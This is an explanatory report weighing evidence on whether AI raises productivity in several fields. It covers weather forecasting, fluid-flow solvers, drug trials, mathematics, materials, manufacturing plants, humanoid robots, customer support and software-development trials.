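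Two studies from October 2026 avoided the averaging problem by testing ensembles. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) examined record heat in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–21% for two AI ensembles.

A simple statistical correction, of the kind weather services routinely apply, cut the physics-based ensemble's share to 9–16%, so much of its error came from a bias that is easy to fix. But the corrected version predicted too many records. On a score that penalises both missed records and false alarms, the corrected version did 14% better than the uncorrected one for forecasts three days ahead, while the AI ensembles did 21% and 24% better than the uncorrected one.

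In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) found that AI ensembles kept their lead even when heat and cold went well beyond the old records. For wind, the lead shrank as speeds exceeded the record by more and as the forecast period lengthened. They also re-examined the single forecasts for 2020 and found that changing only the reference data could reverse the ranking of the models. Wessel and colleagues similarly found that the AI ensembles' clear lead on record heat became inconsistent when they used ERA5 as the reference.

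Readings from 5,778 weather stations offer a more independent check. Against these readings, the AI ensembles scored 7–19% better on records, although 50–52% of the records were still hotter than all of their forecasts, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. The weakness that Zhang and colleagues found therefore seems to affect mainly models that give a single forecast, at least for temperature. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) suggests that even those models provide more information about extremes than HRES in most cases, after statistical adjustments to make the forecasts comparable. It is still unclear how well AI predicts unprecedented rain and cyclones.

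### Why weather services run both

ECMWF (2026) upgraded both its physics-based and AI systems on 12 May and continues to run them side by side. The physics-based system has a finer grid and also models how the atmosphere interacts with the ocean and sea ice. The AI system, AIFS, still takes its starting conditions from the physics-based system, so a change to that system can affect AIFS forecasts (ECMWF, *Newsletter #187*). Researchers have begun to build models that forecast directly from observations, which could eventually remove this dependence.

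NOAA combines AI and physics-based weather forecasts in a hybrid ensemble. ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026) reports that the hybrid consistently beat both the AI ensemble and the physics-based one in early tests. Part of the gain may come from size, since the hybrid has 62 forecasts and the AI ensemble has only 31. Still, NOAA would have little reason to pay for both kinds of forecast if the AI ones made the physics-based ones redundant.

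### Speed-ups that come from a weak baseline

The weather results are convincing partly because ECMWF had spent decades improving the model that AI had to beat. In other fields, researchers often compare AI with a weak baseline. A baseline is the version of the older method that a study uses for comparison, and it is weak if the older method could easily have done better.

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed papers that used machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow, excluding weather and climate. Engineers normally solve these equations with numerical solvers, programs that can be made more accurate by using a finer grid and more computing time. McGreivy and Hakim counted a comparison as fair only if the two methods had equal accuracy or equal running time, and if the solver was efficient for the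 problem. Of 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard solver, 60 (79%) failed at least one of these conditions.

The most cited paper in the review shows how comparing methods of unequal accuracy can create a speed-up. Its neural network predicted a two-dimensional flow in 0.005 seconds, while the solver took 2.2 seconds, or 440 times as long. But the solver used a 256 × 256 grid and was much more accurate. On a 64 × 64 grid, it would have a sixteenth as many points and could take time steps four times as long, so it would do about 1/64 of the work and finish in about 0.034 seconds. The paper's method of comparison would count this as a 64-fold speed-up, even though both runs use the same solver.

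If the coarser grid is accurate enough to match the network, the network is only about seven times faster. McGreivy and Hakim also arrived at a factor of seven when they ran a different solver at similar accuracy on a laptop. They repeated ten published comparisons with stronger baselines, and the solver won seven. Five of the ten were:

| Problem | Published result for machine learning | Result with a stronger baseline |
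|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional flow, the paper above | up to 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Two-dimensional flow, another method | up to 80 times faster | slightly slower |
| A substance carried along by a flow | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Burgers' equation, a simplified model of flow | up to 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Poisson's equation, used to find pressure | up to 12 times faster | 35–500 times slower |

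Training costs can cancel even a genuine speed-up. McGreivy and Hakim recommend reporting how many times someone must use the network before it saves any time overall:

number of uses = (time to generate data + time to train) / (solver time − network time)

Suppose generating the data and training the network take ten hours in total (an invented figure). With the published times of 2.2 seconds for the solver and 0.005 seconds for the network, the network saves more time than that after about 16,000 uses. With a solver time of 0.034 seconds, it takes more than 1.2 million uses.

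Researchers also rarely publish failures. In a sample of 232 abstracts that mentioned results, 220 reported only successes and none reported only failures. The review covers papers up to April 2023 in one area of physics, so its 79% is not an estimate for machine learning in general. Its findings suggest that a large speed-up reported in an abstract is poor evidence that machine learning outperforms existing methods, unless the paper compares them at equal accuracy.

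The weather models pass that test, even though AIFS uses a coarser grid. By the same arithmetic, coarsening the physics-based model's grid from 9 km to the 31 km of AIFS would cut its computation about 40-fold, so the grid difference could explain part of the thousandfold energy saving. But the coarser model would also be less accurate, and AIFS already has smaller errors than the 9 km model on most measures.

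### Proteins and drugs

Protein structure prediction has an unusually good test. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. The organisers of a competition called CASP give teams the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have found but not yet published, so nobody can train on the answers. McGreivy and Hakim recommend similar contests for other fields.

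In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold decisively beat earlier ways of predicting protein structures. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021), Jumper and colleagues reported a typical error of 0.96 ångströms in the position of the protein's backbone, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. AlphaFold's error was smaller than the width of a carbon atom, which is about 1.4 ångströms. However, AlphaFold had learned from structures that laboratories found by experiment.

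Drugs face a much harder test, because a molecule that fits its target may still be unsafe or ineffective in patients. The first analysis of AI-discovered molecules in trials, *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), found a large advantage in Phase 1, which tests safety in a small group, but none in Phase 2, the first real test of whether a drug works. ProMarket attributes the analysis to Boston Consulting Group and gives the historical rates for comparison. The newest figure, from the health data company IQVIA (2026), covers AI-enabled programmes at small and emerging drug companies over the latest three years.

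| Trial phase | AI-discovered drugs, 2024 analysis | AI-enabled programmes, IQVIA | Historical rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 80–90% | 75% | about 50% |
| Phase 2 | about 40% | – | about 40% |

At historical rates, 20 of every 100 drugs that enter trials pass both Phase 1 and Phase 2. At success rates of 75% and 40%, 30 would pass. This would be a substantial gain if it lasted, because ProMarket puts the cost of bringing a drug to market at about $2.6 billion, most of it for trials and failures.

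However, the 2024 analysis covered only about two dozen molecules, so one more failure in Phase 1 would have lowered the success rate by about four percentage points, and even fewer had finished Phase 2. Companies that use AI may also choose safer targets, which would raise their success rate whatever tools they used. And "AI-enabled" is a looser term than "AI-discovered", so IQVIA's figure doesn't show a fall from 80–90%.

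AI-discovered drugs have no meaningful success rate yet in Phase 3, the large confirmatory trial, because the first of them are only now reaching it. IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026) names Insilico Medicine's rentosertib as the furthest advanced. IQVIA found that the industry-wide time from first trial to approval had risen to match the longest of the past decade. AI may be producing better candidates, but it has not yet made drug development faster.

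### Mathematics and theoretical physics

The choice of baseline hardly matters in mathematics. If people have tried and failed for decades to solve a problem, any correct solution beats the existing methods, and other mathematicians or a computer can check the proof.

AI has improved on mathematicians' methods for matrix multiplication. Multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers the usual way takes about n³ operations. From 1969 on, mathematicians found methods that lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and many expected the limit to be 2. In *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), Andreas Maier reports that OpenAI published an AI-generated method in October 2026 that takes about n^2.25 operations, and that outside researchers have since proved the result again. In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that no method can do better, so the exponent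 is exactly 9/4. The proof checker Lean has verified the exponent.

AI settled a famous question about computing, but the practical effect may be small. Lowering the exponent from 2.37 to 2.25 would cut the number of operations needed to multiply two 10,000-by-10,000 matrices about threefold if the constant factor stayed the same. In the earlier record-setting methods, that constant was so large that nobody used them for real calculations.

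*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents have also solved the "dying percolation conjecture" and the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. It notes that AI has made no comparable breakthrough in theoretical physics, and its experiment helps to explain the difference.

In one test, physicists supplied 50 research calculations whose answers were unpublished and couldn't be guessed. A leading expert could typically solve one in a day or less, while a specialist in a neighbouring field would need much longer. One problem was to calculate a property of a black hole in four dimensions. To solve it, an AI agent had to find a paper on the five-dimensional case, adapt the equations and write a program to solve them. GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the final answers right, at an average cost of less than $3 per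 problem. It still got 92% right without internet access, which suggests that it had memorised much of the literature.

The contributors often made these problems by changing part of a calculation they had already published, and the paper describes the collection as "turn-the-crank" research. Before a physicist can work on such a problem, somebody must propose a theory, decide what is worth asking about it and turn the question into a calculation. AI now does the calculation about as reliably as the best specialists, and for far less money, but the test did not cover the earlier steps. Those steps are already done for a famous open problem in mathematics, which may be why AI has made its breakthroughs there first.

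### Materials

A predicted material is useful only if someone can make it and it does something better than existing materials. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that their system had found 2.2 million new crystal structures and predicted that about 380,000 of them were the most stable. The older way to estimate stability is a slow quantum-mechanical calculation. The system learned from the results of such calculations, much as GraphCast learned from a physics-based model.

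The number of predicted compounds is a poor measure of their usefulness. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the predictions in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were all three of new, credible and useful. Many of the predictions were minor variations on known materials. The system produced candidates much faster, but laboratories still have to make and test them.

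*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) appeared to measure the effect of AI on a whole laboratory. It reported that a large American company had given an AI tool to randomly chosen teams among 1,018 scientists. The teams supposedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product prototypes. This would have been better evidence than any benchmark, because it followed discoveries through to products.

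In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the author had been a doctoral student, said it had no confidence in the data or findings and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. The figures still appear in older articles about AI and research, but they are not evidence for or against a gain. No study of similar scale has replaced them.

### Does science as a whole move faster?

Scientists who use AI publish more. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao et al., 2024) compared natural scientists who used AI in their research with those who did not. On average, the AI users published 3.02 times as many papers, received 4.84 times as many citations and became team leaders 1.37 years earlier. However, the researchers could not fully establish that AI was the cause. Ambitious, well-funded scientists may adopt new tools sooner, and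 they would publish more anyway.

Hao and colleagues also found that the range of topics studied shrank by about 5% with the adoption of AI. AI works best where data are plentiful, so it may draw scientists towards established questions. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between searching efficiently near existing knowledge and searching far from it, and considers the net effect on creativity ambiguous.

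If AI leads scientists to try fewer approaches, it can lower the chance of solving a problem even when it makes each approach more likely to work. Suppose ten teams try ten independent approaches, each with a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 65%. If AI doubles each approach's chance to 20% but all the teams try the same two, the chance that at least one works is only 36%. A 5% narrowing is far less severe, so AI could easily produce a net gain at present, but counting papers would not reveal the loss if the narrowing went further.

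Papers are a poor unit of scientific output for other reasons too. A paper can report a new antibiotic or a slight variation on last year's experiment, and each counts as one. If AI makes papers easier to write, their number can rise without any increase in knowledge. Citation counts partly reflect how many people work on a topic, so they favour papers on popular topics. Proofs are at least right or wrong, but they vary just as much in importance. Counting AI's proofs also favours problems that somebody has already stated precisely, since those are the ones AI can attempt.

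Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured what research achieved instead, using results such as the density of computer chips, crop yields and years of life saved. They defined research productivity with a simple equation:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

The density of chips doubled about every two years for decades, but by the 2010s keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity, or progress per researcher, has also fallen in the US economy as a whole, halving about every 13 years.

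On these figures, a one-off doubling of what each researcher achieves would make up for 13 years of decline. To raise growth for longer, AI would have to improve research by more than about 5% every year. Computers, the internet and gene sequencing all arrived during the decline and may have slowed it, but none reversed it, so AI would have to do more for research than they did. The tripling of papers that Hao and colleagues found would offset about 20 years of decline if AI caused it and each paper still contributed as much as before. The data that Bloom and colleagues used end before generative AI came into wide use, so they can't show whether it is offsetting the decline.

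## Is machine learning making factories more productive?

Some factories have probably gained from machine learning, but there is no good evidence yet that manufacturing as a whole has. The best study covers tens of thousands of American manufacturers up to 2021. Those that used more AI were less productive at first, and the ones that survived then grew slightly faster than other firms. Machine learning has not yet been shown to match industrial robots, which added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth across 17 countries.

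### What factories already use

Much factory work was automatic long before machine learning. Fixed automation, such as a bottling line, does one job very fast and can't do any other. A conventional controller on a chemical reactor measures the temperature and adjusts the heating according to how far it is from the target. In statistical quality control, inspectors measure a sample of parts and look for a fault when a measurement falls outside its usual range. A programmed robot repeats a path that an engineer has set, for example to weld the same points on every car body.

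These methods are reliable as long as conditions stay the same. Machine learning can help most where conditions vary, such as when parts arrive jumbled in a bin or a defect can take any shape.

### How much robots added

Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at Work*, compared industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. A simple comparison would be misleading, because industries that are growing anyway can afford more robots. Graetz and Michaels therefore predicted robot use from data that dated from before robots spread. According to *Robots at work*, a summary from the German research institute IZA, they used the share of each industry's working hours in 1980 that went to occupations robots could later replace.

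Industries with more of this work went on to install more robots, and their productivity grew faster. This link with productivity growth did not exist before the robots arrived. Robots contributed 0.36 points a year, similar to what steam contributed in Britain in the second half of the nineteenth century. Over the 14 years, that adds up to about 5%. Graetz and Michaels found no significant fall in total employment.

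However, the estimate may credit robots with some of the effects of computer-controlled machine tools and of moving work to countries with lower wages. Both changes were under way in the same years and may have affected the same kinds of work. Robots' contribution also seems to have shrunk. Data extended to 2017 and to more countries give a similar result for the original period but a much smaller effect for the following decade.

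Even so, 0.36 points is a demanding target for machine learning in factories. Manufacturing is now only about a tenth of the US economy, so its annual productivity growth would have to rise by about 3.6 points to add 0.36 points to national growth.

### Inspection, maintenance, control and scheduling

Factories usually inspect products by eye or with cameras that follow fixed rules, such as rejecting any bottle whose label is more than two millimetres out of place. A machine learning system trains on pictures of good and faulty products, so nobody has to describe every possible scratch. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, note that by 2015 image recognition had an error rate of 5% on ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs, compared with 5.1% for people. That result measures capability, not factory performance. A well-run factory also produces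 few defects, so the system has few examples of faulty products to learn from.

Factories pay most of the cost of a machine-learning inspection system before it inspects anything. If training and installation cost $100,000 (an invented figure), that is 10 cents a unit for a factory that makes a million units and $10 a unit for one that makes 10,000. These systems therefore suit factories with long production runs better than workshops that make each product to order.

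Factories usually maintain machines by replacing parts on a fixed schedule or waiting for an alarm when a reading such as vibration passes a set limit. A machine learning system checks readings from many sensors for patterns that preceded past breakdowns. Its value depends heavily on how often it raises false alarms. Suppose 10 of a plant's 1,000 bearings are about to fail, and the system catches nine of them but also flags 5% of the healthy ones. Engineers then have about 59 bearings to inspect, which costs $29,500 at $500 each. Preventing nine breakdowns saves $90,000 if each would have cost $10,000. At $2,000 per breakdown, the savings are only $18,000 and the plant loses money. Most published savings figures come from vendors, whose customers may have much costlier breakdowns than the average plant.

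Process control can use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different settings and learns which give better results. McElheran and colleagues point out that the trials can be expensive. If a line makes 100 good parts an hour and spends ten hours on settings that yield only 90, it loses 100 parts. If it then finds a setting that yields 103, it needs about 33 hours at that setting to make up the loss.

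The best-known results in process control also come from vendors. The Japanese automation company Yokogawa reported that its system ran part of a chemical plant for 35 days in 2022, and later that it had cut steam use there by 40%. That cut is relative to workers adjusting the valves by hand, so it doesn't show how the system would compare with a good automatic controller.

Factories can already schedule jobs with simple rules, such as doing the most urgent order first, or with optimisation software that searches for the best sequence. Developers train a machine-learning scheduler on simulated factories until it can choose the next job quickly. Researchers often compare it with the simple rules, which are a weak baseline for any factory that could run the optimisation software. A better test would switch a real factory at random between the machine-learning scheduler and the optimisation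 software, and count the orders finished on time under each.

### What happened to American manufacturers that adopted AI

McElheran and colleagues measured whole plants and firms, so their results include the disruption that tests of a single system leave out. They worked with the US Census Bureau to survey about 28,500 plants in 2021, averaging 172 workers each. Managers reported whether they used AI in six functions, including quality control, maintenance and scheduling, and whether they used particular technologies such as machine vision. The researchers combined the answers into an index of AI use. They used a second dataset on about 55,000 firms, with results for 2012, 2017 and 2021.

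The survey came before ChatGPT, so the study covers predictive AI rather than generative AI. It also separates AI from older statistical forecasting, which 65% of plants already used.

The main difficulty is that well-run plants may adopt AI sooner and would be more productive even without it. The researchers addressed this in three ways. They compared plants similar in size, equipment, management and other software. They compared each firm in 2017 with itself in 2012, assuming that almost no firm used AI then. They also used managers' answers about what had held back AI in their plants. The table gives the estimated effect of one standard deviation more AI use, which is a typical difference between plants or firms.

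| Comparison | Outcome | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Similar plants in 2021 | Total factor productivity | −1.3% |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | Total factor productivity | −1.9% |
| Plants with and without a reported lack of AI expertise | Total factor productivity | −44% |
| Surviving firms, 2017 to 2021 | Labour productivity growth | +0.3% |
| Surviving firms, 2017 to 2021 | Employment growth | +0.8% |

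The 44% loss is scaled up from a small difference in AI use between plants. Plants whose managers did not name a lack of AI expertise as a barrier used 0.083 standard deviations more AI than other plants and were about 6% less productive per worker. If expertise in AI affects productivity only by leading plants to use more AI, this difference in use caused the whole 6% loss. Scaling up to a full standard deviation, about twelve times the observed difference, gives a 54% loss in labour productivity. The same method gives a 44% loss in total factor productivity.

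The calculation also multiplies errors by twelve, so if those plants were 1% less productive for some unrelated reason, this alone would look like an 11% loss from AI. The researchers found some support for their assumption. In workshops that make products to order, and in firms with a single plant, the answer about expertise predicted neither AI use nor productivity. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 13% to one of 65%, and the estimate applies only to plants whose use of AI depended on having the expertise, about 3% of the sample.

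The losses of 1–2% are a better guide to the typical manufacturer, although they may be too small if well-run plants adopted more AI.

Firms that used more AI in 2017 grew faster in employment, sales and productivity over the next four years, but the recovery was modest. The 0.3% gain in labour productivity was only about a sixth of the earlier 1.9% loss. The two measures differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the average adopter had not made up its loss by 2021. McElheran and colleagues could not tell when the gains would exceed the losses. They warn that the growth estimates, which leave out firms that closed before 2021, are probably too favourable.

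### Why older plants lost most

Age made a large difference. For the firms observed in 2012 and 2017, the study's estimates imply that one standard deviation more AI use changed productivity by roughly:

effect = 0.079 − 0.031 × log(age of the firm in years)

A five-year-old firm would gain about 3% and a 50-year-old firm would lose about 4%, with gains turning to losses at about 13 years. The survey of plants shows the same pattern, with losses concentrated in plants at least 25 years old.

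Older plants had more to disrupt because many relied on routines for learning from their workers, such as reviewing performance figures with people on the line and making sure everyone knew the production targets. Old plants tended to drop these routines when they adopted AI, which McElheran and colleagues estimate could explain about half of the productivity loss. Plants that adopted AI also held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. They really did produce less with what they had, whereas the loss in the original J-curve is mostly a matter of measurement.

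Losses were smaller at firms that were expanding into new markets. They also appeared smaller at plants that continuously made a few products, where a machine learning system gets plenty of similar data. When one plant adopted the technology, other plants in the same firm seemed to benefit from its experience. The estimate of that benefit, about 40% higher labour productivity, comes from the same kind of method as the 44% loss and deserves the same caution.

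These results mean that a vendor's figure for a single machine can be accurate even as the plant around it becomes less productive, not that AI is bad for factories. Current systems are far more capable than those of 2021 and may be easier to install, but that alone would not stop a plant from abandoning routines that worked.

### How many manufacturers use it now

*AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (Garcia Luna, 2026) reports that about 12% of US manufacturing businesses used AI, according to a Census Bureau survey published in April. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of plants at 22.8% in 2021. The lower recent figure may not mean that AI use fell, because the surveys asked different questions and counted different things. The 2021 survey listed specific uses and technologies, which helps managers remember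 AI inside other software, while the newer one asks whether businesses used AI in the previous two weeks. The newer survey also counts businesses, most of which are small, rather than individual plants.

Surveys that repeat the same question show manufacturers' use of AI growing rapidly. The share using it to produce goods more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, according to Garcia Luna. Quartz's *Fed finds AI isn’t rapidly replacing jobs yet* reports that 26% of manufacturers in the New York area had used AI in the six months before August 2025, up from 16% a year earlier. The 12% figure is probably out of date, since the share for all US businesses rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

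But a manufacturer that uses AI may not use it in the factory. Inzonex's *How EU manufacturers use AI* reports that in 2024, 27.1% of European manufacturers with AI used it for marketing and sales, and 26.2% used it for production. The OECD's *AI in manufacturing* calls adoption in the European Union "modest and highly fragmented". In the 2021 American survey, 43% of plant managers named cost as a barrier, and 28% could not see a use for AI in their plant.

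### Robots that learn general skills

A programmed robot needs every part to be in the expected place. Developers of general-purpose robots instead train a model on recordings of people or robots doing many tasks, and the model turns camera images into movements. If this works well enough, one robot could switch between jobs without an engineer programming each job. Many of these robots are humanoids, because factories and warehouses are already designed for the human body.

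Some robots can now do tasks in places they have never been. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robot maker Figure tested its humanoids in 30 unfamiliar homes on tasks such as folding towels and making beds. They completed 56% of the trials, while a version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed only 9%. These are the company's own results, and they come from homes, which are less orderly than factories.

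Sales of humanoid robots are growing, but mostly outside manufacturing. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*, citing Counterpoint Research, puts worldwide shipments at more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, with most of the recent growth in theme parks, shops and public venues. China has just over two million industrial robots in its factories, according to AI Magazine's *BMW*. If all of those humanoids had gone to Chinese factories, they would have increased the number of robots there by less than 2%.

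Humanoid robots are still mostly being tested in factories and warehouses. BMW has demonstrated Figure's latest robot at its plant in South Carolina and expects it to put parts in the order the assembly line needs. The logistics company GXO plans to use up to 1,000 of Apptronik's humanoids over four years, but only if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). Learned control is also spreading to other kinds of robot. HumanoidMegaHub reports that Amazon runs a large robot model on 500 machines.

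### What a 99% success rate means on a production line

A robot that succeeds 99% of the time can still reduce a production line's output by a sixth. On a line that normally performs 600 operations an hour, the robot fails six times in every 600 operations. If each failure stops the line for two minutes, those operations take 72 minutes instead of 60.

| Success rate | Failures per hour of running | Output lost |
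|---|---|---|
| 99% | 6 | 17% |
| 99.9% | 0.6 | 2% |
| 99.99% | 0.06 | 0.2% |

Suppose the robot replaces one of 20 workers on this line. Hours worked fall by 5%, but at 99% reliability output falls by 17%, so labour productivity drops by about 12%. A seemingly small improvement in reliability, to 99.9%, would instead raise labour productivity by about 3%. With ten robots on the line, each 99% reliable, there would be 60 failures for every 600 products, and output would fall by two thirds.

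A short demonstration can't show whether a robot succeeds 99% or 99.9% of the time. A robot with a 99% success rate has an 82% chance of completing 20 operations in a row without a mistake. To be reasonably confident that the rate is at least 99.9%, a factory would need to see about 3,000 operations without a failure, which would take five hours at full speed. Older kinds of automation can also delay production. McElheran and colleagues mention Tesla, which confirmed that automation problems had held up production of its Model 3.

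Robots' error rates are falling, and they don't have to reach zero. Figure's data on human behaviour cut the failure rate in its home trials from 91% to 44%. Getting from 44% to 0.1% would take nearly nine more halvings. That would take until about 2035 at one halving a year, but only about three years at one every four months. Factory robots should start from a lower failure rate, because a factory can control the lighting and the position of parts. HumanoidMegaHub reports a 99.9% success rate for the robot maker RoboForce, although that rate means little without the task and the number of attempts.

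Robots can also become useful if their failures cause less delay. If a robot notices that it has dropped a part and picks it up within ten seconds, instead of losing two minutes, six failures an hour take up one minute rather than twelve. In a warehouse, a dropped box may delay only that box, so warehouses are an easier place to start using robots than assembly lines.

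## Does AI make office work and software development more productive?

AI speeds up many office and programming tasks, but most firms had seen no effect on their overall productivity by early 2026. In the largest trials, customer support workers with AI resolved 15% more problems an hour, and software developers with AI completed 26% more tasks. Those trials tested systems that are now several years old. Newer systems can do much more and can complete some entire freelance projects, but their effect is harder to measure because many people no longer want to work without AI.

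### Customer support and early coding assistants

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 people who answered customers' questions by text chat for a software company. An AI tool suggested replies, which they could use, edit or ignore. The company gave workers the tool at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who didn't have it yet.

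Workers with the tool resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Newer and less skilled workers became faster and gave better answers, while the most experienced gained little speed and gave slightly worse answers. The likely reason is that the tool had learned from past conversations which replies worked, so it gave beginners advice that the best workers didn't need. Workers with two months' experience and the tool did as well as workers with more than six months' experience and no tool.

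*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2024) combines three experiments with 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. The companies gave randomly chosen developers GitHub Copilot, which at the time mainly suggested the next few lines of code. Developers who used it completed 26% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%.

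Both results come from tools that are now out of date. The support tool used a model from the GPT-3 family, and the Copilot of 2022 and 2023 could not carry out a task by itself. The studies are still useful because they followed thousands of people doing their real jobs.

Evidence on other office work is thinner. Downes (2026), a technology commentator, summarises preliminary results for four kinds of task. AI improved the quality of monitoring processes and drafting technical specifications, and it made people faster at explaining information to others. It made no observable difference to organising and planning.

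### Experienced developers who slowed down

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, found that AI made developers slower. METR ran the trial with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each of the 246 tasks. Defining the tasks in advance avoids a weakness of counting pull requests, which is that a developer can split the same work into more of them.

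Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted that it would cut the time by nearly 40%.

The trial did not show that AI slows down programming in general. Its developers knew their code so well that they had less to gain from help than most people, and they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than current models. In a note on how it presented the trial, METR (2025) said the finding that people misjudge their own speed-up was much more robust than the slowdown.

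### Why the follow-up trial failed

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks now took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept that condition. The trial therefore missed many of the people who expected to gain most from AI.

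Between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they had left out tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

For example, a developer might have ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. With AI, five take nine hours each and five take two, so the total falls from 100 hours to 55, a saving of 45%. If the developer keeps the two-hour tasks out of the trial, the researchers measure a saving of only 10%.

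Agents also made it harder to record time. A developer might work on one task for an hour while an agent ran on another, then record an hour for each, so the data would show two hours of work instead of one. Some developers didn't finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless concludes that recent models speed developers up materially. This is probably right, since the known selection problems lower the trial's estimate, but the trial can't establish the size of the speedup.

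### Comparing new models with older ones

Researchers can avoid the refusals by giving everybody AI and varying which model they get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes a model (trains it further for a particular purpose).

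People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is a large difference between two models released in the same year. But it comes from one task, and that task is the kind that suits AI best, because a computer can measure how fast a program runs. The pilot also doesn't show how much faster either group was than people without AI.

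A natural experiment earlier in the year found almost no difference between models. On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Fable 5 for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 Fable users on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Most switched to Opus 4.8, which scores 11 percentage points lower on a software engineering benchmark. Hua compared changes in their work with changes in the work of 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable.

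The share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5, with an interval from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher. Developers also opened about as many pull requests without it: 4.8 a day before its release, 5.0 during its suspension and 5.2 after the suspension. Hua also examined five ordinary model upgrades and found no increase in the acceptance rate.

However, acceptance is a weak measure of useful work here. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% of those merged had been approved by the person who submitted them. The Fable users already had 93% of their pull requests accepted before the model came out, so a better model could hardly raise that rate. After the suspension, they named Fable in only 27% of their pull requests, which would dilute any benefit.

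METR's pilot measured how long people took to reach a fixed result, while Hua counted accepted changes without knowing how long people worked on them or how much each achieved. If Fable helped developers make larger changes, or finish the same number in less time, Hua's figures would barely change. Her study is good evidence that a higher benchmark score doesn't necessarily lead to more pull requests, but the claim in its title is broader.

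### Why faster work may not mean more output

Surveying more people reduces the random error in self-reports but doesn't remove a shared bias. If most users overestimate how much time AI saves them, as METR's developers did, the average from a survey of 10,000 people will also be too high.

People also change what they do when AI makes some tasks faster. Before AI, a manager would not spend ten hours building a chart that was only as useful as two hours of other work. With AI, the chart is worth making because it takes one hour. The manager makes it ten times as fast but gains only one extra hour's worth of value. METR (2026) explains that the speed-up on the tasks people choose after getting AI is therefore likely to be larger than the gain in value, while the speed-up on their old tasks is likely to be smaller. To separate the two effects, METR now surveys people about the value of their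 work as well as its speed.

Poor quality may appear only after a trial has ended. Software can pass its tests and still fail months later, or be so hard to understand that later changes take longer. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data from the software company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were producing more, but the time spent reviewing code, the number of bugs per developer and the number of failures per pull request had grown several times faster than their output.

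These figures are a warning, but they don't prove that teams are worse off. In a hypothetical case where failures rose from two to five per thousand changes while output rose by 30%, the failure rate would have grown five times as fast as output, but the team could still be better off. The data also can't separate the effect of AI from other changes during the same period.

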